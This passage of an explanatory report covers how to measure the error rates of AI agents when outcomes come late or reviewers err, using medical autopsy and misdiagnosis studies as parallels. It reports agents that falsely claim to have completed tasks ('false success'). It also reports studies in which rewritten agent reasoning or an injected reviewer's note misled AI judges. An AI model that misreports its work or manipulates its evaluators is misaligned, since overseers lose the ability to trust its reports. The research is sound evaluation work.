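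Zhou made 11 of the planted defects more realistic by basing them on objections that the AI reviewer had raised during earlier work. But these are kinds of error that an AI reviewer can find, since errors it had overlooked could not enter the benchmark this way.

Some of the natural errors in Zhou's project were of a different kind. A person discovered that a trusted, human-written routine was dropping the data from one of the telescope's three detectors. In another analysis, the agents reported a strong correlation across several black holes without recognizing that gas had distorted two of the observations. This was a mistake of interpretation, which a reviewer could have missed even after checking every line of code.

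A company can compare planted and natural errors directly by giving its reviewers old work in which someone later found a natural error, without telling them about it, and measuring how often they catch it. If they catch a much smaller share of these than of the planted errors, the planted ones are too easy. This comparison still leaves out the natural errors that are hardest to find, because nobody has found them yet.

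## Outcomes that arrive late or never

Planted cases come with known answers, but most of an agent's work is real, and it may take months to find out whether that work was right. A company that wants to count errors from what happened next can run into four problems:

- The outcome is delayed. An agent changes a payroll program in March, and its mistake first affects somebody's pay in December.
- Nobody records the outcome. A traveler takes the connection that an agent booked and never learns that a direct flight was cheaper.
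- The company learns the outcome only in selected cases. It investigates the refunds that customers complain about and no others.
- The company relies on a proxy, an early sign that stands in for the outcome. It counts a software change as correct because the change passed its tests.

Waiting longer helps only when the outcome is delayed. A company that waits a year for complaints will still hear nothing from customers who never noticed the mistake.

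### Checking only some of the cases

Autopsy is the clearest medical example of selected outcomes. According to *Autopsy as an Outcome and Performance Measure*, US hospitals once performed autopsies after 40 to 50 percent of deaths, but by 1994 the rate was below 6 percent, excluding forensic cases.

Those few deaths are not a random sample. Doctors may ask for an autopsy when a case has puzzled them, which would make errors more common in the sample than among all deaths. But families can refuse, and a doctor who is wrongly confident of the diagnosis has no reason to ask, so errors could also be less common in the sample.

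*Factors associated with misdiagnosis* covers 2,076 patients who died over 14 years, 289 of whom had an autopsy. Pathologists found a major error in 30 percent of the autopsies, or about 87 patients. The rate among all the deaths would be 4 percent if none of the other 1,787 patients had a major error, and 90 percent if all of them did. Neither extreme is believable, but the autopsies alone cannot rule them out.

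The same arithmetic applies to agents. Suppose a company accepts 1,000 tasks from an agent, follows up 100 of them and finds that 12 were wrong. If it chose the 100 at random, its best estimate of the error rate is 12 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 7 to 20 percent. If it doesn't know how the 100 differ from the other 900, it can only say that the rate lies between

12 / 1,000 = 1.2%

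and

(12 + 900) / 1,000 = 91.2%

The distance between these limits equals the share of tasks that nobody checked, here 90 percent. Checking more tasks narrows the range, but slowly. *Comparison of antemortem clinical diagnosis and post-mortem findings* describes an intensive care unit with an unusually high autopsy rate of 53.3 percent, where 23.1 percent of autopsies contradicted the clinical diagnosis in some way. Even there, the rate for all deaths could be anywhere from 12 to 59 percent. The paper cites an earlier conclusion that autopsy rates of 30 to 40 percent or more probably give fairly accurate estimates for intensive care. That may be right, but it depends on an assumption about how much the unexamined deaths differ from those examined.

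A company can make similar assumptions. If it followed up the 100 tasks because customers had complained, the other 900 are probably no worse, which would put the overall rate between 1.2 and 12 percent. If it assumes only that the unchecked tasks go wrong between half and twice as often as the checked ones, the range is 6.6 to 22.8 percent.

A better use of its time is to check some of the 900 at random. If it checks 100 and finds four errors, it can estimate about 36 errors among the 900, and so 48 in all 1,000 tasks, a rate of 4.8 percent. Allowing for chance, the range is roughly 3 to 10 percent. The 100 extra checks narrow the range from 90 points to about seven, without any assumption about why customers complain.

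### Looking back from a bad outcome

Another approach is to start with a known bad outcome and look for an earlier mistake. Lin, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, did this with insurance records of Americans aged 65 and over. They took 302,837 hospital admissions for ten dangerous conditions, including stroke and heart attack, and checked whether an emergency department had recently seen the patient and sent them home. A patient who goes home with dizziness and has a stroke a week later may have had warning signs that the doctor missed.

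But older people go to emergency departments for many reasons, and somebody might go in with a sprained wrist the week before a stroke. Lin and colleagues estimated how often such coincidences happen by choosing random dates for other patients with similar health risks and counting how many had gone home from an emergency department in the days before.

Of the 122,289 stroke admissions, 9.7 percent followed such a visit within 30 days. The background rate was 4.0 percent, so the estimated share of stroke admissions that followed a missed diagnosis was

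9.7% − 4.0% = 5.7%

The subtraction estimates the number of errors but can't show which cases were errors. Lin and colleagues had no medical records to confirm individual cases, so they call them potential errors. The estimate depends on how far back they looked. For all ten conditions together, it was 3.2 percent with their main window of nine days, 4.0 percent with 14 days and 5.3 percent with 30 days.

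The method misses anyone who never reached the hospital, which may partly explain one odd result. Patients with bleeding in the brain were less likely to die within 30 days of admission if an emergency department had sent them home earlier (31.5 percent against 37.5 percent). This is probably because doctors sent home the patients with the mildest symptoms, and some of those who got worse died before anyone could admit them.

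A company could use a background rate in the same way. Suppose it has had 500 software outages, and in 90 of them (18 percent) an agent had changed the affected component during the previous week. Agents change components all the time, so some of those changes would have preceded an outage by coincidence. To estimate how many, the company picks random dates on which similar components were working and finds that an agent had changed the component in the previous week in 13 percent of cases. The difference of 5 percentage points suggests that agents contributed to about 25 of the 500 outages.

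The comparison has to use components that people and agents change about equally often, as Lin and colleagues matched patients by health risk. It would still mislead if the company tends to send agents to components that are already failing, because the agent's change would come shortly before an outage it didn't cause.

The result is also a share of outages, not an error rate for the agent. If the agent made 10,000 changes over the same period, 25 outages would be one per 400 changes. Lin and colleagues' 5.7 percent has the same limitation, because it is a share of strokes and doesn't measure how often emergency doctors misdiagnose the patients they see.

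### Following merged code forward

Software projects keep a public history of every change, so researchers can also see what later happens to an agent's work. A developer or agent usually proposes a set of changes as a *pull request*, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the code. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for pull requests that fixed something an agent had merged within the previous 30 days.

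Takerngsaksiri and colleagues first treated any later fix that touched at least one of a pull request's files as a possible fix for it. By that rule, 22.9 percent of agents' merged pull requests had a possible fix, but most of these were coincidences. The researchers had people label a sample of the pairs of pull requests and possible fixes, and had an AI judge label the rest, instead of subtracting a background rate. This left 4.5 percent of the agents' pull requests with a fix for something they had introduced. A second check of the judge found that about 90 percent of the fixes it confirmed were real.

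Of human developers' pull requests from the same period, 2.34 percent needed fixing, compared with 3.68 percent of agents'. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95 percent interval 1.10 to 2.39). Review before merging may explain part of the difference. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61.4 percent of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review, so some of the errors may have been missed because nobody checked for them.

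Problems are fixed only after somebody notices them, so 4.5 percent is closer to a minimum than to an error rate. The figure also leaves out problems that took longer than 30 days to fix.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues excluded pull requests that they could not follow for the full 30 days, so that all the rest had the same chance of being found faulty. It is easy to forget this precaution and underestimate the error rate. Suppose an agent does the same amount of work every week, and 1 percent of each week's work is found to be wrong in each of the four weeks after delivery. The true four-week rate is 4 percent. But a company that checks the last four weeks' work together will find errors in 1 percent of the newest batch, 2 percent of the next, then 3 and 4 percent, for an average of 2.5 percent. This mistake is especially easy to make after an upgrade, because the new model's work is the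 most recent and its errors have had the least time to be found.

### Tests as a stand-in for maintainers

Companies that can't wait for outcomes usually rely on a proxy, which for code is most often a set of automatic tests. METR, the independent evaluator investigating Anthropic's incidents, measured how well tests predict what maintainers would accept. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real problems in open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 solutions written by AI agents as they would any other pull request, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written the code.

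Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human solutions that the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68 percent of these. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, so a model with a 34 percent acceptance rate would score 50 percent. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the agent solutions that passed the tests. Without it, the acceptance rates were between a third and a half of the test scores.

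Some rejected solutions were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the problem. The difference matters to a company measuring an error rate, because badly formatted code may still work correctly.

The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better. METR points out that the agents had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise the code after review. The study is therefore better evidence about the tests than about what agents can do. The maintainers' verdict is itself a proxy, since they judged the code without waiting to see whether it worked for users.

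### How long agent-written code lasts

A later proxy is whether anybody changes the code after it is merged. If agents write poor code, developers might soon have to replace it. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested this idea in *Will It Survive?* by following 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 pull requests in 215 projects until somebody changed each line or 2025 ended.

The reported hazard ratio compares how likely agent and human lines of code are to be changed at any given moment. A ratio below 1 means agent lines last longer. When every pull request counted equally, the ratio was 0.83 (95 percent interval 0.75 to 0.93), so agent code lasted longer than human code in the same projects. When every line counted equally, the ratio was 0.91, but the interval of 0.69 to 1.20 was too wide to show a difference.

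They explain the effect of this choice with an invented example. One pull request adds 10,000 lines, and somebody reformats all of them a week later. Another 99 pull requests add ten lines each, and nobody changes those lines. The share of work that was later changed is 91 percent when counted by lines and 1 percent when counted by pull requests.

In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), the same three researchers analyzed the code in 88 ways, varying choices such as how to follow a line when it moves and what counts as a change. For agents that work under close human supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, nearly all the estimates indicated that the code lasts longer. For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on the method. The table shows how many of 22 analyses gave each result under three approaches.

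| How they compared Devin's code with human code | Lasts longer | No clear difference | Changed sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across projects, treating lines as independent | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| Across projects, allowing for lines that change together | 1 | 18 | 3 |
| Within projects, allowing for lines that change together | 0 | 22 | 0 |

A single edit can change thousands of lines in one project, and counting each line as separate evidence made the intervals in one of the Devin analyses about 50 times too narrow. Another problem is that, in comparisons across projects, Devin's code might seem short-lived just because Devin works on projects that change quickly. The analyses in the last row avoid both problems, and none of them found a difference.

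Requiring a longer follow-up period can change the result. When Rahman and colleagues kept only the pull requests that they could follow for at least eight months, the hazard ratio for Devin in one analysis rose from 0.90 to 1.70, mainly because the restriction removed 62 percent of Devin's lines and left a different set of work. A company that analyzes only old tasks could have the same problem if it has recently started giving its agents different work.

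The larger difficulty is that survival is a poor measure of correctness. Developers change good code to add features. They also leave bad code alone when nobody uses that part of the program or, as Rahman and colleagues acknowledge, when nobody has found the defect. Rahman and colleagues looked for signs of hidden defects by comparing why developers changed agent and human code. Bug fixes made up 35.6 percent of edits to agent code and 32.5 percent of edits to human code, which is little evidence of a difference.

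Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, reached a less favorable conclusion by counting corrections separately. They followed code in 182 projects for about a year. Developers changed agent code about as often as human code overall, but they made corrective changes at a 46 percent higher rate, a difference that overall survival would not have shown.

That result also depends on how the edits are sorted by type. Xia and Miller mainly used fixed rules, with a language model for the unclear edits. When Rahman and colleagues repeated the analysis on their own data, agent code had a 32 percent lower rate of correction if the edits were sorted mainly by keywords, and a 37 percent higher rate if language models sorted them. Neither result was statistically significant.

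Of these measures, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' count of confirmed fixes is probably the most relevant to unnoticed error, because each fix is evidence of a particular mistake. The count suggests that agents' code from the first half of 2025 needed somewhat more fixing than human code. The survival results don't contradict this, because code can last longer on average and still contain more bugs.

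### Failures that stay silent

All these measures depend on somebody eventually noticing the problem. Wu (2026) runs a personal assistant built from AI agents, which carries out about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to his phone. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, he documents 22 incidents in which the assistant failed while passing every automatic check. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days.

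In the 13-hour case, the agent wrote a note that it had finished a task and happened to save it under a filename the software reserved for its own instructions. As a result, the model answered every message with a code meaning that nothing needed attention. The software removed that code before sending the reply, so the user received nothing.

The 60-day failure was a backup to an external drive. The operating system was blocking both the backup and the tools that Wu used to investigate. The tools returned empty results, which his scripts recorded as normal.

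In a third failure, which was more misleading than silence, error messages from a technical fault got into material that a model was supposed to summarize. The model turned them into an analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a website for sharing AI models), and the assistant sent it out in a routine digest.

The system had 4,286 tests and 827 other checks, but about 70 percent of the incidents were found because a person read the output and thought something looked wrong. The tests found almost none. Wu notes that this is partly because of how he selected the incidents, since a problem that the tests caught never became a silent failure, but he does not think the selection explains why people found such a large share. He acknowledges that he may be an unusually attentive user. Still, the finding is a good reason for a company to have somebody regularly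 read a random sample of its agents' work, even when all the checks pass.

The range of 13 hours to 60 days covers only failures that somebody found. As Wu points out, it omits any that were still silent when he finished. The system had also been running for only about three months, so no failure could have stayed silent longer than that. The longest silent failure may well last more than 60 days.

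Wu also found that the checks that existed beforehand would not have fully caught any of the first 15 incidents. The checks he added afterwards would largely prevent 13 of them from happening again.

### Turning late discoveries into tests

An error that took months to surface can therefore still help test later agents. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called Foresight-SWE on this idea. They searched open-source projects for pairs of pull requests in which one introduced a defect and a later one fixed it.

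One pair comes from Pytest, a tool for testing Python programs. A developer changed Pytest to recognize virtual environments, the folders that hold a project's installed packages, by looking for a standard marker file. The change passed review. After 23 days, users reported that environments created with the tool conda didn't contain that file, so Pytest was running tests from other people's packages. A fix followed two days later.

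For each pair, Patel and colleagues restore the project to its state before the original change and give an agent the original task, without mentioning the later defect. They then run the tests from the original change on the agent's code to check whether it completed the task, and the tests from the later fix to check whether it avoided the defect. A new agent can therefore be tested on a problem that originally took months to appear, with a result the same day.

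The benchmark has 212 pairs from 35 projects, with a median of 88 days between the original change and the fix. A study with only a 30-day follow-up, like Takerngsaksiri and colleagues', would have missed at least half of these defects.

On average, 11 models completed the original task in 60.7 percent of cases. They completed it and avoided the later defect in only 14.8 percent, about a quarter of the cases they completed. Claude Opus 5 had the best combined score, 24.5 percent. When Patel and colleagues described the defect to five of the models and asked for a repair, the models succeeded 91.2 percent of the time, so they could usually fix the defect but had missed it the first time.

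Instructing the models to consider cases that the task didn't mention helped some of them. GPT-5.6 Sol's combined score rose from 18.4 to 31.6 percent, while its success on the original tasks fell by only about two points. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse on both measures when given the same instruction.

### How much of the delayed truth this recovers

In typical tasks, the share of code that passes its tests but has a hidden defect is probably lower than the three quarters these scores suggest. Patel and colleagues chose only tasks in which a human developer had made a mistake that reviewers missed, so such mistakes are easy to make in these tasks. An autopsy study would have a similar bias if it examined only cases already known to have been misdiagnosed.

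The scores are too generous in another respect. An agent may avoid the human developer's mistake but make a different one, which the tests from the later fix would not catch. Foresight-SWE also leaves out every defect that nobody has discovered, and many that developers fixed without adding a test. The benchmark therefore measures how well agents avoid a set of known mistakes, which is useful for comparing agents but does not give an agent's error rate.

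A company could build a smaller version from its own history. Each time someone discovered a late error, an engineer would save the original task, write a test for the error and run the test on every new agent before using it. This would probably work best for errors that tend to recur. Wu's experience suggests that it would catch few new kinds of failure, since his checks had not been designed to cover the problem in 12 of his 15 incidents.

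The method also needs an outcome that a computer can reproduce. A test can reproduce Pytest's failure in a conda environment, but that test exists only because people installed the faulty version and complained. Suppose a new agent solves the same task in a way that works with conda but causes trouble for people who use a less common tool. Nobody has installed that version and complained, so there is no test for the problem.

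When outcomes are people's decisions, even the known ones are hard to reuse. Suppose an agent offers an unhappy customer a $20 refund and she closes her account. A counterfactual rerun could show that a newer agent would have offered her $50, but she never received that offer, so no log contains her response. The company could have an AI model play the customer to predict her reaction, though it could check such predictions only by comparing them with the reactions of real customers.

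The company can randomly assign future customers to the old agent or the new one and compare how many leave. This would measure the average difference between the agents, but only after the customers had decided whether to stay. It would not show whether the customer who left would have stayed for $50.

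## Reviewers who make mistakes of their own

When a company has neither a test nor a known outcome to check an agent's work against, a person or an AI judge has to read the log and decide whether the agent made a mistake. These reviewers will sometimes flag sound work and pass faulty work, and their mistakes affect the measured error rate. Clinical researchers have studied this problem for decades, mostly by giving the same patient's file to several doctors.

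### How much a verdict depends on the reviewer

The two internists in the Swiss hospital study agreed on 299 of 347 files, or 86 percent. High agreement was easy to reach because most of the files contained no error. If each internist had flagged 15 percent of the files at random, they would still have agreed on about 75 percent.

In 2001, Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer published a study of how far such judgments diverge. A US report had recently estimated that medical errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 patients a year. Hayward and Hofer had doctors rate how likely it was that better care would have prevented each of 111 deaths at seven hospitals for military veterans. According to *Errors in the report on medical errors?* (2001), the study covered 383 reviews by 14 internists. California Healthline's *JAMA Study Refutes IOM Report Estimates of Medical Errors* reports that, by the doctors'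 ratings, the best care could have prevented 22.7 percent of the deaths, and 6 percent were probably or definitely preventable. But different doctors often rated the same death very differently.

Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016), in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, reanalyzed the 383 reviews with Hofer's help (they count 13 reviewers, not 14). Differences between the deaths accounted for 23 percent of the variation in the ratings, and some reviewers being generally harsher than others accounted for 17 percent. The other 60 percent was inconsistency from one review to the next, such as a reviewer reacting unusually to one file. In a second set of 191 deaths in British hospitals, differences between the deaths accounted for 27 percent. A single doctor's rating therefore contained much more noise than information about the death.

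Averaging several reviewers helps. If one review has reliability r, meaning the share of variation that comes from the cases themselves, the average of k independent reviews has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.25 and 12 reviews, the reliability of the average is 3 / 3.75 = 0.8, the level that Manaseki-Holland and colleagues use for deciding about a single death. Hardly any hospital could afford to have 12 doctors review each file. An estimate for a whole hospital needs fewer reviews of each death, because it also averages over many deaths.

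Noise also inflates the count of preventable deaths. Suppose a typical reviewer would put every death in a sample at 10 percent preventable. Individual ratings would still vary, and a researcher who counted the few above 50 percent would report preventable deaths where the typical reviewer saw none. In the British data, the middle half of the ratings ran from 3 to 28 percent. After Manaseki-Holland and colleagues removed the noise, that range narrowed to 7 to 18 percent, and fewer than 1 percent of deaths in either country came out as probably or definitely preventable.

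Leape (2001), who had worked on one of the studies behind the national estimate, attacked the original study in *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?*. Hayward and Hofer had concluded that only 0.5 percent of the patients would have survived another three months in good condition, and Leape pointed out that 6 percent of 111 deaths is just seven patients. He also suspected that many doctors resented the published figures and wanted to find fewer errors. He is right that the sample is small, and 49 of the 111 deaths had only one review, so any figure below 1 percent is unreliable. The small sample does less to weaken the finding that doctors disagree, which the British data support.

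### Knowing how the case ended

People who review a death know that the patient died. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested whether knowing the outcome changes how reviewers judge the care. They took 21 cases in which an anesthetic had harmed the patient and wrote a second version of each, identical except for the outcome. If the real patient had recovered, the patient in the second version was permanently injured, and vice versa. They then asked 112 anesthesiologists whether the care had been appropriate.

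The care in each pair was the same, so the patient's outcome should not have mattered. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues cite the experiment among the evidence that doctors find more fault with care when the patient does badly.

The same bias could affect reviews of agents. Suppose an agent deletes a folder without checking for a backup in two runs, and a backup exists in only one of them. The decision was equally careless both times, but a reviewer who sees how the runs ended may excuse the one with the backup. In customer service, the bias probably hides errors more often than it exaggerates them, because most conversations end politely. When the airline's agent wrongly cancelled a customer's reservation, the customer was satisfied and the AI judge passed the run.

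### Why reviewers overcount rare errors

Even a fairly accurate reviewer will exaggerate the number of errors when errors are rare. Suppose an agent makes an error in 2 percent of its runs, and a reviewer has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. In 1,000 runs, the reviewer will flag

- 16 of the 20 runs that contain an error, and
- 49 of the 980 sound runs.

In total, the reviewer flagged 65 runs, or 6.5 percent, more than three times the true error rate. The reviewer missed only four errors but raised 49 false alarms, because far more runs were sound than faulty.

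Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect blood tests and correct for it with the Rogan-Gladen formula:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015 / 0.75 = 2 percent, which is correct.

The formula works only if the company knows the reviewer's specificity very accurately. Suppose the specificity is really 97 percent but the company believes it is 95. The reviewer will flag 16 faulty runs and about 29 sound ones, or 4.5 percent of all runs. The formula gives (0.045 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75, which is about −0.7 percent. A negative error rate is impossible, so the company would know something was wrong. A mistake in the other direction is harder to notice. If the specificity is 95 percent and the company believes it is 97, the formula gives a believable 4.5 percent, more than twice the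 true rate.

Measuring specificity precisely enough takes many runs known to be sound. If a reviewer wrongly flags 10 of 200 such runs, the 95 percent interval for the specificity is roughly 91 to 97 percent. If the reviewer then flags 6.5 percent of the company's runs, the corrected error rate could be anything from zero to about 5 percent. With 100 false alarms in 2,000 sound runs, the range narrows to 0.6 to 3.1 percent, and that assumes the company knows the sensitivity exactly.

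### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

Doctors reviewing deaths have no set of files that they know to be sound. Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017), in *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, tried to do without one by using latent class analysis, which estimates reviewers' accuracy from the pattern of their disagreements. The method assumes that every death belongs to one of two hidden groups and that, within each group, reviewers' ratings are independent of one another. A computer then finds the group sizes and reviewers' rating habits that best reproduce the observed ratings.

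Four doctors rated each of 480 deaths at a hospital in Ottawa on a scale from 0 to 100. Kobewka and colleagues estimated that 8.4 percent of the deaths (95 percent interval 5.2 to 11.6) belonged to a group they called "possibly preventable". If a rating above 50 counts as a flag, a single reviewer flagged only 25 percent of the deaths in this group (the sensitivity) and 0.6 percent of the others (a specificity of 99.4 percent).

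These reviewers would have undercounted the group, because they missed more deaths than they wrongly flagged. Only 2.66 percent of all ratings were above 50. The Rogan-Gladen formula turns this into

(2.66% + 99.4% − 100%) / (25% + 99.4% − 100%) = 8.4%

The match with the analysis does not confirm the 8.4 percent, since all the numbers come from the same model. The estimates were also very uncertain, with an interval for the specificity that ran from 55 to 99.7 percent.

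It is also unclear what the 8.4 percent measures. Even in the "possibly preventable" group, half of the ratings were in the lowest quarter of the scale, and Kobewka and colleagues think that better care would have saved only some of these patients. There were only four deaths that at least half of the reviewers thought the hospital could have helped prevent, in patients they expected would otherwise have been alive three months later. The method also treats agreement among the four reviewers as evidence that they are right, even if they all tend to make the same mistake.

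### Agents that claim to have succeeded

AI judges are cheap enough to run on every log, but they have biases, including a tendency to accept the agent's claims. Suppose an airline's agent tells a customer that it has updated her reservation and refunded $686, but the airline's database has no record of either. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this *false success*, which occurs when an agent claims to have finished a task but the state of the system shows that it has not.

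Advani collected 9,876 tau2-bench runs by eight models from around the end of 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The checker had failed 1,730 of them. False successes made up 45 percent of the failures on airline tasks and 47 percent on retail tasks, but only 3 percent on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check whether the fix has worked. That check may keep the share low, but one setting with 15 cases is too little evidence to prove it. About 6 percent of all 9,876 runs were false successes.

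The rate also varied between models, from 13 percent of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. On AppWorld, the simulated set of apps, agents built on older models claimed success in 76 percent of the failed runs where they reported a result.

Advani then asked five models from 2024 and 2025 to judge a sample of the tau2-bench runs, and used AUROC to measure how well they told false successes from real ones (guessing gives 0.5). The best score was 0.64, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached when Advani removed the agent's closing message. Giving the judges the full specification of each task did not produce a better score.

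The judges seem to have relied on the agent's tone. Three of them rated failed runs as much more complete when the agent ended with a confident message than when it admitted that it could not finish. Newer judges may be less influenced by tone, but a judge that sees only the conversation and the tool calls still has to infer what the database contains.

Simple programs did better. Advani trained classifiers that count words and phrases in the log. They reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks they had not seen in training and took about a millisecond per run. On AppWorld, a similar program that used only the sequence of tool calls reached 0.95, partly because agents in false successes had often read data without changing any. But it was separating false successes from failures that the agents had admitted, which is easier and less useful than separating false successes from real ones.

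Advani also reports that when each method flagged a tenth of the runs, the classifier found 72 percent of the false successes and the best judge found 13 percent. This comparison exaggerates the gap. The published precision figures imply that about 7 percent of the runs the classifier was tested on were false successes, compared with about 45 percent for the judge. Even a perfect judge that flagged only a tenth of its runs would therefore have found about 22 percent of the false successes. The AUROC figures don't depend on the share of false successes, so they are better evidence that the classifier did better.

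These programs also learn the vocabulary of one kind of work. When Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, their AUROC fell to about 0.7. Recovering most of the loss required 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind, so a company still needs another way to find out which runs were false successes.

An agent's stated reasoning can mislead a judge, just as its closing message can. In an example from *Gaming the Judge* (2026), an agent had to book a stay from March 30 but clicked on March 31. The judge detected the mistake. When the researchers rewrote the agent's reasoning to say that the website had confirmed the right date, the judge passed the run, although the clicks and screenshots were the same. Such rewriting made judges built on models from 2024 and 2025 pass more failed runs, and warning them not to trust the reasoning reduced the effect but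 did not eliminate it.

### Notes from an earlier reviewer

A judge can be misled even when it can inspect the database or run the code itself. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave judges these tools and then tried to mislead them with a single sentence. In one example, an agent had to move 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge opened the database, found all 200 rows and passed the run. When the researchers added a note saying that an expert had already reviewed the run and found some requirements unmet, the judge found the same 200 rows but failed the run.

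Brown and colleagues had four models from 2025 and 2026 judge runs from five sets of tasks. Each model first judged a run three times without a note, and the majority verdict counted. The researchers then repeated this with a note claiming the opposite of that verdict. The note overturned up to 40 percent of the correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the tasks. On four of the five sets, a note claiming failure overturned more correct verdicts than a note claiming success.

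More powerful models were not clearly safer. In 75 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's harmful reversals and 67 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion, and then deferred to the note, as in the database example. The smaller models more often stopped investigating early or invented evidence.

Both Claude models also changed their verdicts more often in runs where they investigated for longer. The correlation was weak, and difficult runs probably cause both long investigations and doubtful verdicts, so this doesn't show that investigating made the models easier to mislead.

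In tests on Sonnet 4.6, a note that asserted an error influenced the judge far more than one that asked it to look for the error. Assertions from an expert had the most influence and those from an earlier AI judge had the least. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run led the judge to overturn about one in ten correct verdicts. Companies can easily create this problem by accident, for example by having a cheap model screen every run and passing its opinion to a better one.

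### Changing the review instruction

Reviewers also need a standard for what counts as an error, and changing that standard can change the error count more than replacing the reviewer. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's notes. They ran 142 consultations, some recorded with actors and some scripted, through three commercial products and obtained 565 notes. Some errors were serious. Two products included physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls, and one named a patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug.

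Claude Opus 5 searched the notes for anything that might be an error. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each reviewed 5,898 of these candidates, with instructions to reject any they could defensibly reject, and a third model settled disagreements. Of the 565 notes, 31.3 percent contained at least one error that survived this review.

Fox and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5 review the 1,295 candidates from 115 of the notes again. This time they told it to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the patient's record. The model, the settings and the evidence stayed the same.

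| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld as errors | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, "reject if defensible" | 9.3 percent | 27.8 percent |
| GPT-5.5, "reject if defensible" | 17.8 percent | 54.8 percent |
| Both, with a third model settling disagreements | 10.3 percent | 27.8 percent |
| Claude Opus 5, "keep if worth correcting" | 79.0 percent | 96.5 percent |

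Replacing one strict reviewer with the other doubled the share of notes flagged. Adding a second reviewer and a tiebreaker did not change that share, but changing the instruction raised it from 28 to 97 percent.

The effect depended on the kind of error. For complaints that text was under the wrong heading, the reviewers upheld about 4 percent under the strict instruction, while Claude Opus 5 upheld 88 percent under the other. The instruction also changed how the products compared. Under the strict instruction, the share of candidates upheld was 4.5 times as high for the worst product as for the best. That ratio fell to 1.2 under the other instruction, and two of the products swapped places in the ranking.

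Fox and colleagues don't claim that either standard gives the true rate. The Rogan-Gladen formula can't be used to choose between them, because it requires the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity, which are undefined until somebody decides what counts as an error. A company that wants tidy records might count a misplaced sentence, while one that only wants to know how often a note could harm a patient would not.

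Two doctors checked samples of the results without knowing which candidates the reviewers had upheld. Between them, they judged 32 of the 33 upheld candidates in their samples to be real errors, but also all 13 of the rejected ones. This weakens the support that the first figure gives the strict count. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all the candidates may have been real errors, or that the doctors may tend to accept whatever they are asked to check. Including some candidates known to be false would have helped to show which explanation was right.

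### Agreeing with doctors and missing errors

Choosing the AI judge that agrees most with human experts can give bad results, as a study of emergency departments shows. *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED* (Marks, Gibney and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models found missed diagnoses in 288 real cases from nine US hospitals. In 191 cases, the department had sent the patient home and the hospital then admitted them within 72 hours. In the other 97, the patient went to an ordinary ward and needed intensive care within a day. Two doctors reviewed each case, and a further discussion or a third doctor settled any disagreements. The doctors found 39 missed diagnoses.

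The table compares the models that agreed least and most with the individual doctors. The agreement score corrects for chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the doctors | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Returning patients: missed diagnoses found | 18 of 21 | 9 of 21 |
| Returning patients: sound cases flagged | 75 of 170 | 29 of 170 |
| Intensive care: missed diagnoses found | 10 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
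| Intensive care: sound cases flagged | 28 of 79 | 2 of 79 |

GPT-5 mini agreed with the doctors almost as well as the doctors agreed with each other (0.78 on average). Yet it found only 10 of the 39 missed diagnoses, the fewest of any model. It agreed so well because most cases contained no error and it rarely reported one. A rule that passed every case would have matched the final verdict 86 percent of the time, more often than any of the six models, but would have found none of the missed diagnoses.

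The two groups of patients also show why a company can't measure a judge's accuracy once and reuse the result. GPT-5 mini flagged 20 percent of the returning patients, while the doctors found errors in 11 percent. In the intensive care group, it flagged 3 percent, while the doctors found errors in 19 percent. If someone used its accuracy on the returning patients to correct its count for the intensive care group, the Rogan-Gladen formula would give an error rate of −54 percent.

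Doctors could still save time by using the models to select which cases to read. Marks and colleagues estimate that the best model for each group would have cut the reading from 24 hours to about 12, with at least 80 percent of the missed diagnoses still among the cases read. That is probably optimistic, because they picked the models and cutoffs using the same cases they used to calculate the saving. The models date from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may be more accurate.

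### Checking records and steps

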